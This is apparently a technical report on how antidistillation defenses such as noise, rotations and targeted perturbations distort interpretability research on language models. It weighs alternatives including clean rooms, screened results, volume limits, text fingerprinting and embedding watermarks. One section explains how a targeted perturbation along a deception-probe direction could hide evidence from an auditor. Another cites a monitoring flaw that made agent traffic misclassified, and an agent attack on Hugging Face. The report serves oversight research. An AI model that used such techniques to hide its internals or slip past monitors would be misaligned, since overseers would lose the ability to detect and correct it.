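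A probe can also keep its accuracy while changing direction. Yeung reduced the activations to the 256 directions with the most variation. The sentiment probe lost only half a point of accuracy, but the cosine between its new and old directions was 0.50, compared with an average of 0.80 when the probe was trained on a different sample of clean data. This might not matter to a researcher who only wanted to detect sentiment, but one who wanted to know where the model represents it would get the wrong answer and couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy.

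A secret rotation doesn't harm a probe that one team trains and uses within one account, because the probe's weights rotate with the activations.

A targeted perturbation is more dangerous because it varies with the text and may not average out. Suppose it moves false statements 1.5 closer to true ones. The class averages are now 0.5 apart, and the probe's accuracy is 69% no matter how many statements the researcher collects. A perturbation can also make a probe appear to detect a property the model doesn't represent. If the clean activations don't differ between the classes, but the perturbation moves one class by 1, the probe's accuracy is 84%.

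A perturbation biases a study's result only if it is correlated with the property under study, which could easily happen by accident. A perturbation meant to degrade a student model's mathematics would probably alter activations on mathematical passages differently from those on other passages, so it would distort any study that compared the two. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

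### Sparse autoencoders

Noise added to activations makes a sparse autoencoder look worse than it is. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and the provider adds noise with a variance of 0.25. A perfect autoencoder would reconstruct the signal without the noise, so it would fail to explain $0.25/1.25=20\%$ of the variance in the data. A researcher who didn't know about the noise might think the autoencoder had missed a fifth of what the model computes, and add features that fit only noise.

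Yeung's main experiment measured how altering activations changes the features an autoencoder learns. It used activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on 20 million tokens, and autoencoders with 12,288 features. Yeung trained one autoencoder on the original activations and others on altered copies. An original feature counts as retained if its correlation with some feature in the new autoencoder is above 0.9 on fresh text. Most of the figures come from single runs, each with one random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

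| Change before retraining | Features retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one value in a million | 70.5% |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 8 bits, entries rescaled | 53.8% |
| Random noise, 1% of the activation's length | 51.2% |
| Rounding to 4 bits, entries rescaled | 38.0% |
| Original data with a new random seed | 23.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits, one scale per vector | 15.6% |
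| Reduction to 256 directions | 7.8% |

The list of features is so unstable that an almost undetectable change to the data removes 29.5% of it. Most of these features have shifted rather than vanished, since lowering the required correlation to 0.7 raises the retained share from 70.5% to 89.8%. The share retained after a change of seed is therefore a fairer baseline than 100%. By that standard, careful 4-bit rounding does less harm than changing the seed, while crude rounding and the loss of directions do more.

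A researcher can reduce the problem by training several autoencoders and relying on features that recur. Yeung found 774 such features among the 4,860 that were active often enough to compare. Of these recurring features, 88.8% survived careful 4-bit rounding and 58.9% survived crude 4-bit rounding. With ten times as much training, autoencoders with different seeds agreed on 42.3% of features, but agreement with the one trained on crudely rounded data did not change.

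Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of this damage. The autoencoders failed to explain about 13.6% of the variance under both 16-bit and careful 4-bit rounding, even though the 4-bit rounding retained far fewer features. Reconstruction error, which overstates the harm from noise, can therefore fail to reflect the harm from rounding.

These tests cover only mild noise. In the worked example, the noise has half the signal's standard deviation, which is 50 times the strongest relative noise Yeung tested. A defense would probably need strong noise, because a student easily averages out weak noise. Yeung also found that the loss of features depended on the model, layer and amount of training, so the percentages won't transfer directly to another model.

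A researcher who already has an autoencoder trained on clean activations can tolerate much more rounding. When Yeung passed carefully rounded 4-bit activations through the original autoencoder, every active feature kept a correlation above 0.9 with its clean values, compared with only 36.7% of active features after crude rounding.

A secret rotation makes an autoencoder trained on clean activations useless, because its weights no longer match the activations. The researcher would have to train a new one. If the clean activation is $a=Df$, where $D$ is the decoder and $f$ the feature values, then a rotation $R$ gives $Ra=(RD)f$, so the same sparse features still describe the rotated activation. This follows from the algebra, but Yeung's experiments don't test it for a secret rotation, because they rotated the activations before rounding and undid the rotation before training.

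A targeted perturbation could create false features. If it shifts the activations for mathematical passages in a consistent direction, an autoencoder may learn that direction as a feature, and a researcher who reads the passages would label it "mathematics". The perturbation could also suppress a real feature.

Suppressed features would be hard to notice because features often fail to activate on unaltered data too. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write passages similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind check of passages that had failed to activate their feature, human raters judged 79% indistinguishable from real examples. If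 a "deception" feature is inactive on a passage whose activations were altered, the researcher can't easily tell whether the alteration or the feature itself is the cause.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages, so random noise affects it less than it affects a single activation. If the provider adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every activation, the noise in each entry of a vector computed from $n$ pairs has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With 1,000 pairs, that is about 22 times smaller than $\sigma$.

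Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much noise a steering vector can withstand when the noise is added to protect the privacy of the examples used to make it. For each of seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, they averaged 290 to 1,000 difference vectors, each scaled to a length of at most 1. They then added noise once, to every entry of the average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On multiple-choice tests with four models, the noisy vectors worked about as well as the clean ones.

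In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, such as Llama-2-7B, this noise adds up to a length of about $0.02\times 64=1.28$, which is longer than the steering vector. The noisy vector therefore points at least 52 degrees away from the original, contrary to Goel and colleagues' suggestion that the noise doesn't change the direction much. A more likely explanation is that a model barely responds to most random directions.

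The results for freely written text are less reassuring. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, graded Llama's answers from 0 to 10. In the hallucination test, steering was meant to increase hallucination, and the score was 3.92 without steering, 4.04 with the clean vector and 3.94 with the noisy one. Noise also removed most of the gain for sycophancy and refusal, but the noisy vector scored higher than the clean one on two other behaviors. Differences this small and inconsistent may come from the grading.

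In Yeung's tests, careful 4-bit rounding also left steering vectors practically unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9999. Crude 4-bit rounding lowered the similarities to 0.79 and 0.88, and the vectors had clearly different effects on the model.

If the provider applies a secret rotation to the activations it shares, a steering vector the researcher computes from them is rotated too. Adding that vector to the model's real activations would push them in an almost unrelated direction. The provider can fix this by rotating the vector back inside its own system before adding it, which doesn't reveal the rotation to the researcher.

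Averaging over more prompts may not remove a targeted perturbation. If the true steering vector is $(2,0)$ and the perturbation differs between the two sets of prompts by $(0,1.5)$ on average, the researcher gets $(2,1.5)$, which is 37 degrees off. The extra component might also make the model perform worse, because the provider chose it to harm a similar model. The researcher could mistake the drop in performance for a side effect of the behavior they were steering.

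### Activation patching and the output matrix

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causes a behavior. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the model's second answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried information about the city.

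Altering the activations shown to researchers need not affect activation patching, because the provider can copy the original activations from one run to another inside its own system and return only the model's answer. But if a researcher receives an altered activation, edits it and sends it back, the model computes with the alteration.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested how models react to noisy activations, as part of a study on hiding users' prompts. The model continued from a noisy activation while an attacker tried to identify the original prompt among up to 50,000 candidates. None of the 1,536 settings tested across five models both preserved the model's original top token at least half the time and kept the attacker's success rate at or below half.

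The privacy half of that test doesn't apply to distillation, because someone copying a model already knows the prompts. The other half shows that strong noise can change the model's answer even when the researcher has edited nothing, so a fair patching study would need a control run in which the researcher sends back the altered activation unedited.

The size of an alteration also doesn't predict its effect. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open model, Bell removed the 128 directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive. This changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.06, while keeping those directions and removing all the others changed them by several units. The pattern was reversed in the GPT-2 family.

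Researchers can also multiply an activation from any layer by the output matrix to see which tokens have the highest logits at that point. In the earlier three-token example, the activation $(2,1)$ gives logits of 2 for token A, 1 for B and 3 for C. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the activation, C no longer has the highest logit 18% of the time. Fine rounding would change the top token only when the two highest logits were nearly equal.

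A secret transformation can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. If the provider returns the sum and difference of the two entries, $(3,1)$, and the researcher uses the original output matrix, the probabilities are 26%, 4% and 71% instead of the true 24.5%, 9.0% and 66.5%. In a full-sized model, a random rotation would be easier to notice because most of the favored tokens would be unrelated to the text. A targeted perturbation would be harder to notice because it moves the activation toward that of a slightly worse proxy, so the researcher might conclude that the model itself predicted poorly at that layer.

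### Replication between teams

Noise can make a correct result look like a failed replication. Under B4B, a team that has queried more broadly gets noisier vectors. One team could report 97.7% for the probe in the worked example while another reported 81%, even though both ran the same experiment correctly. They could reconcile the results only if the provider told them how much noise each had received.

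If each account has a different secret rotation, teams can't directly compare their activations or probes. Suppose true and false statements have clean activations of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Team A receives them unrotated and uses the probe $(1,0)$. Team B receives them rotated by 90 degrees, as $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. On Team B's activations, Team A's probe gives zero for both statements, while Team B's own probe, $(0,1)$, separates them perfectly. A shared dictionary of sparse features fails for the same reason.

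The teams could still match features without comparing directions, by running the same public passages through their autoencoders and correlating when the features are active. They could also use their vectors for those passages to work out how one rotation relates to the other, but a provider might forbid this because copiers can use the same method to combine data from different accounts.

Even with unaltered data, many of the features two teams found would differ. Changing the random seed left only 23.0% of features intact in GPT-2, and 15.7% and 18.4% in two layers of Pythia-1.4B, another open model. Each secret alteration adds another possible cause of disagreement that the teams can't rule out.

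Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires stable access to the same model, even after the company releases an update. The alteration must also stay the same, because if the provider changes the rotation or perturbation between two studies, the second team gets different data from the same model.

### Whether the defended model is the deployed one

Some defenses, such as nasty training, change a model's weights. If the company serves the changed model to its customers, researchers who study its activations are studying the deployed system. If only researchers get the changed model, their findings may not apply to the one customers use.

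A model's features can change even when its performance stays similar. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared its features before and after with the same sparse autoencoder. Rounding to 7 bits improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 5.6%, but 18.7% of active features now had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.9 with their original values. At 6 bits, that share rose to 48.7%, while perplexity worsened by 4% in one test and improved by 3.5% in another.

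The original model's perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 in the check, both very high for a model of this kind, so the model may not have been working normally. A better score after rounding is therefore weak evidence that rounding preserved the model's behavior.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) report more optimistic results in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found that autoencoders trained on the original models still worked with only slight losses. For an attention layer in Gemma, the original autoencoder scored 0.852 on one measure of how well the rebuilt activations preserve the model's output, compared with 0.824 for an autoencoder trained on the reduced model.

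The two studies are compatible because Gupte and colleagues mostly judged the autoencoder as a whole, while Duan followed individual features. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well even if the meaning of the feature labelled "deception" has changed. Neither study used an antidistillation defense, and nasty training, by design, changes a model more than compression does. A company that defends only the research version of a model would need to compare the features or probes a study relies on, as well as the two models' benchmark scores.

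### Evidence altered by the company under audit

An auditor with access to the deployed model may still receive altered activations. The company that alters them has an interest in the audit's result. Even if the company acts honestly, the auditor has to trust its account of what the alteration does.

A company could use the calculation that harms a student model to hide a problem from an auditor. Suppose the auditor's probe detects deception along one direction, and deceptive and honest passages are 2 apart on average along it. A company that knew the direction could shift the deceptive passages by 2 and make the averages equal. If each of an activation's 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of about 1, the activation's length is about 64, so the shift is about 3% of that length. By comparison, careful 4-bit rounding changed Yeung's activations by about 10%. Telling the auditor the maximum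 size of an alteration therefore gives little assurance.

The auditor also could not rely on checking that the altered activations still produce the right output. The Mistral result shows that removing 128 directions can leave a model's output almost unchanged, and the evidence an auditor needs could lie in directions like these.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor must rely on information from the company. At the highest of their four levels, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. A secret targeted perturbation would probably keep evidence from the model's internals at the lower levels, because the auditor could not verify what the company had removed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind their findings, which would have to include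 the assumption that the alteration hid nothing relevant.

Disclosing how the activations were altered would help auditors, but it would also help attackers trying to copy the model. In one of Bell's tests, adding noise only in chosen directions reduced an attacker's success rate to 7%, but an attacker who knew those directions removed the noise and succeeded every time. An honest auditor could remove it the same way, so a defense that relies on secret directions has to withhold them from auditors as well as attackers.

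### When altered access is better than none

A developer could reply that the realistic alternative is no access to activations at all, which is a good argument for some studies. If the provider adds random noise and publishes its strength, researchers can estimate averages, compare layers and develop new methods. They can also use the activations to generate hypotheses. For example, an evaluator might notice an odd feature, guess that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor, and type the phrase to check. Because the model's behavior can confirm the guess, the guess can be useful even if it came from activations with a targeted perturbation.

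Random noise also makes negative results less reliable than positive ones, because it usually hides a real pattern and rarely creates a false one. A probe that reaches 81% accuracy on noisy activations from a large set of new statements has almost certainly found a real pattern, but a probe that finds nothing may have failed because of the noise. With a targeted perturbation, neither kind of result is reliable without an independent check.

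The reply is weakest for safety audits, where the auditor often wants to show that something is absent. Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper access partly to reduce false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Noise makes false negatives more likely, and a targeted perturbation can cause them systematically. Altered access may be worse than none, because a company could say that outside experts had examined its model's internals and found no problem, when the alteration might have hidden one.

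## Restricting and tracing access instead of degrading the data

A developer can leave the activations accurate and control who works with them, where they work and what information leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues favor this approach, as do Charnock and colleagues. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee.

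The table applies four such arrangements to interpretability research. A developer can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sees | What can leave | Studies it rules out | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | Exact activations, on the developer's machines | Approved notes and results | Side-by-side comparison of several companies' models; publishing the data | In the developer, to supply the real model and not to block unwelcome findings |
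| Results only | Scores, averages and charts | The same, after screening | Browsing activations for surprises; reanalysis elsewhere | In the developer, to run the researcher's code faithfully |
| Vetting and contracts | Exact activations | Whatever the contract allows | Replication by anyone without approval | In the researcher, to keep the data safe |
| Volume limit | Exact activations for a few passages | All of them | Training large sparse autoencoders; searching for rare behavior | In the researcher, not to pool data with others |

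### Clean rooms and clean teams

A clean room is an isolated physical or digital workspace where people can examine sensitive material but can't take it away. Companies planning a merger use them to study each other's secrets before the deal closes. A clean team is a group of people who are allowed to see the material but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest.

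*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists suitable controls. The evaluator works on a virtual desktop that connects only to approved model interfaces and blocks the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. To see the most sensitive material, the evaluator has to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Logs record everything the evaluator does.

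A researcher in a clean room can train probes and sparse autoencoders on exact activations, which avoids the errors that altered data would cause. But logs that the developer can read would conflict with a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want the developer to be unable to observe or influence an auditor's tests because it could otherwise prepare its model for them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues instead suggest that the developer monitor evaluators' activity to check that it stays within the agreed scope. Doing both is hard unless someone other than the developer holds the logs.

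A secure enclave, hardware that hides a computation from the machine's owner, might protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

A recent visit shows how working inside a company can help outside evaluators find flaws. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

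That summer, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even on site, they could not query the model involved. Both visits dealt with monitoring and agents' behavior, so they provide little evidence about how well interpretability research would work under the same conditions.

### Sending out results but not activations

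Under a stricter arrangement, the researcher's code runs on the developer's machines and only the results leave. Research centers that hold health records already screen material before releasing it, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend the same screening for AI evaluations.

Screening is harder than it sounds, as a short derivation shows. Suppose the developer releases average activations but never an average over fewer than 999 passages. A researcher asks for the average over 1,000 passages, $m_{1000}$, and then for the average over the first 999, $m_{999}$. The activation for the last passage is

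$$a = 1000\,m_{1000} - 999\,m_{999}$$

so two permitted averages reveal one forbidden vector. Rounding the averages helps. With three decimals, each entry of an average is off by at most 0.0005, but the error in the recovered activation can reach about 1. If the activation's entries have a standard deviation of 1, that hides much of the vector and hardly affects the averages.

Some results are too large to screen by eye. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and 4,096 entries per activation has about 268 million numbers in its decoder. The developer might let the researcher export only feature labels and a few examples, but without the autoencoder's weights, another team could not apply those features to new text.

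### One score or 10,000 vectors

Suppose a team wants to know how accurately a probe separates true statements from false ones in 10,000 prompts. The developer could run the probe and return one score, or hand over the activation at the end of each prompt. If the probe is right 9,000 times, its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. There are only 10,001 possible scores, so the score carries at most 13.3 bits. The standard error follows from the score and adds nothing. The 10,000 vectors, with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, take up about 655 million bits, or 82 megabytes. As before, these sizes are only upper limits on what a student could learn.

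| Data released | Size in bits | What the team can check | What a student could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy score | 13 | Overall accuracy | Almost nothing |
| Right or wrong for each prompt | 10,000 | Accuracy by topic, clusters of errors | One bit per prompt |
| The probe's numerical score for each prompt | 160,000 | Also its confidence and other thresholds | One direction of each activation |
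| The activation vectors | 655 million | Also new probes and other directions | The full activation at that layer |

The team can't tell from an accuracy of 90% alone whether the probe scored 98% on 5,000 statements about geography and 82% on 5,000 about history. They also can't tell whether it is detecting the word "not", which most of the false statements contain.

The standard error may be wrong too, because the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 10,000 prompts are ten versions each of 1,000 statements, and the probe gets either all ten versions of a statement right or all ten wrong, the true standard error is 0.95 points. The team also can't fit a second probe to see whether it finds the same direction, or confirm that the developer used the right layer.

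The list of right and wrong answers is a good compromise because it takes up 1,250 bytes and lets the team find both the weak topic and the clustered errors. The numerical scores reveal more about the model, since each is the activation's component along the probe's direction plus a constant. A team with scores from 4,096 independent probes on the same prompts could solve for the activations, so the developer would have to limit the number of probes as well as prompts.

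### Vetting, contracts and limits on volume

A contract can penalize copying, though it doesn't alter the data or stop anyone from copying it. Besides non-disclosure agreements, Brundage and colleagues suggest professional sanctions and liability for breaches. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that under strict enough terms, an evaluator could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

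The same contract can suppress a study's findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers get only a narrow right to redact sensitive details. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Using such a clause to hide a bad result would defeat the purpose of an audit.

Volume limits are simple to enforce but reduce statistical power. In the earlier paper on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent researchers from getting statistically significant results. Suppose one probe is 90% accurate and another 92%, each tested on separate prompts. With 1,000 prompts each, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 each, the difference is 4.9 standard errors.

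A cap of 10,000 vectors would therefore allow many probe studies. It would rule out training most sparse autoencoders, since even Yeung's small ones needed activations from 20 million tokens. It is unknown whether the cap would stop someone from copying the model. Liu and colleagues copied a commercial image encoder with 5,000 queries, but a language model is much harder to copy.

### Judging queries as a group

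Javaheri and colleagues distinguish response-level defenses, which act on one answer at a time, from batch-level defenses, which examine a set of related queries together. ADS and summaries of reasoning traces both work at the response level. A mathematician and someone trying to copy the model may ask for the same proof, so removing steps from the answer hurts both. A batch-level defense might be able to distinguish them by their other queries.

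Response-level restrictions can still make sense for dangerous subjects. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's safeguards against cybersecurity queries to Claude Fable 5, which reportedly stopped a rival from distilling the model's cybersecurity skills. Outside researchers studying those skills would need an exemption.

Javaheri and colleagues propose batch-level defense but did not build or test one. They infer from public reports that companies' existing versions detect copying only after it has happened. Copiers make their queries hard to link by spreading them over many accounts and locations. A working version could also catch people who use a model to grade a rival model's answers during training, or who search automatically for prompts that bypass its safeguards. B4B is a simple, related defense that tracks each account's coverage separately.

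Approved researchers should be easier to monitor than anonymous customers because the developer knows who they are and what they plan to do. If a team is approved to study statements about geography, a million programming prompts would stand out. But a team approved to train a sparse autoencoder would still look like it was copying the model, as it would under B4B. The developer can then ask for an explanation before restricting the team's access.

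### Fingerprinting a teacher's text

A developer can also try to prove afterwards that someone trained a student on its model's text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ADS calculation to choose tokens that should make a student recognizable instead of less capable. Xu and colleagues present the method as an alternative to hiding reasoning traces.

The method builds on an older watermark. Before each token, a function takes the last two tokens and a secret key and picks half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The list changes with every pair of tokens, so a reader sees no pattern. The older method adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. Xu and colleagues instead use a proxy student's probability $q_t$ for each token $t$:

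$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t\ \text{is green}] - L\big), \qquad L=\sum_{t\ \text{green}} q_t$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $L$ is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. The teacher then samples as in ADS, with $\lambda\Delta_t$ added to its log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues derived this formula by replacing the downstream loss in ADS with $L$ and assuming that all the logits respond about equally to training. Computing it takes one proxy run per token.

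With only two possible tokens, one green and one red, the score gap between them is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the green token's probability. The gap is largest when the proxy gives both tokens equal probability and almost disappears when it gives one of them nearly all the probability. The invented example below assumes that the teacher and proxy agree and that the temperature is 1.

| Green token's probability | Undecided | Nearly certain of the red token |
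|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 0.1% |
| Older method, $\delta=5$ | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| Fingerprinting, $\lambda=64$ | Almost 100% | 0.11% |

The older method produces a wrong digit about one time in eight when the correct digit in a sum is a red token. Fingerprinting does not change the digit and puts nearly all of its signal into word choices such as "So" or "Next".

To test a suspect model, the developer gives it many passages with different final pairs of tokens. It then computes $g$, the average probability that the model's next token is green. If the developer can see only text, it samples one token after each passage and counts the green ones. A model that never trained on the fingerprinted text should score close to 50%. For $n$ passages, the chance that such a model scores $g$ or higher is at most

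$$p = \exp\big(-2n\,(g-0.5)^2\big)$$

With 10,000 passages, a score of 51% gives a limit of 0.14, which proves nothing, but 52% gives 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, conversation and programming, and it generally gave stronger evidence than the older method for the same loss of quality. In their most realistic test, on GSM8K, the developer saw only the suspect model's text, didn't know its training data and had used a proxy from a different model family. The fingerprint identified 55% of 100 students, compared with 24% for the older method, and flagged none of 100 innocent models. With a sample of that size, the false-accusation rate could still be up to about 3%.

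The teacher in that test solved only 67% of the problems, while the same model solves about 89% of similar ones without a watermark. Few companies would therefore fingerprint every answer this strongly. Xu and colleagues expect companies to do so only for suspicious accounts, but the signal weakens as the share of fingerprinted text in the student's training data falls.

### Watermarks in rewritten traces

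Ma and colleagues can also use their trace rewriting to plant a watermark instead of hindering students. The rewriting model inserts a secret association, in the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the traces, and a student that trains on the traces learns it. To check whether a suspect model trained on the traces, the developer gives it prompts containing the trigger and looks for the target in its responses.

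The table shows the share of 100 GSM8K trials in which the test detected the watermark, for students of the watermarked teacher and for models not trained on its traces.

| Model | Students found, 5 queries | Students found, 20 queries | False alarms, 5 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

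Rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy again, from 88.8% to 91.0%. The older green-list method detected no Llama students in the same test, but 20 queries is a small sample for a statistical method.

The watermark survived when the copier paraphrased the traces or deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign. Deleting those tokens also made the student much worse at mathematics. A copier who wanted legal or medical reasoning could remove equations without losing much, so the developer would need a different form of watermark for those subjects. Neither group's main experiments cover a student that goes through reinforcement learning after distillation.

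A developer could adapt either method to research access by giving each approved team its own key or trigger, which would show whose copy had leaked. Testing 50 keys would multiply the chance of a false match by up to 50, so for the 52% score in the earlier example, the upper limit on that chance would rise from about 0.0003 to about 0.017. Neither group tested this extension of its published method.

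### Tracing copied activations

Both methods mark text. They would not reveal a student trained on activations that the teacher computed from ordinary human writing.

The nearest equivalents are watermarks for companies that sell embeddings. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* describes an early one, EmbMarker, which moves the embeddings of texts with certain trigger words toward a secret target. The owner then checks whether a suspect model's embeddings do the same. Paraphrasing can remove the trigger words, so *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* uses regions of the embedding space instead. The provider picks a secret target embedding $w$ and several regions far from it. Any embedding $e$ that falls in one of the regions becomes

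$$e' = \frac{e+\lambda w}{\lVert e+\lambda w\rVert}$$

and all the others stay exact. To test a suspect model, the provider compares its embeddings of texts from inside and outside the regions. If the texts from inside lie significantly closer to the suspect's own embedding of the target text, the model probably trained on the watermarked vectors.

Applying this to a language model's activations would raise two problems. The test needs vectors from the suspect model. An embedding service sells these, but a chatbot doesn't return them. The watermark also changes some of the data researchers study. If $e$ and $w$ are perpendicular vectors of length one and $\lambda=0.2$, the marked vector points 11 degrees away from the original. The watermark moves every marked vector toward the same target, so a sparse autoencoder might learn the watermark as a feature of the model.
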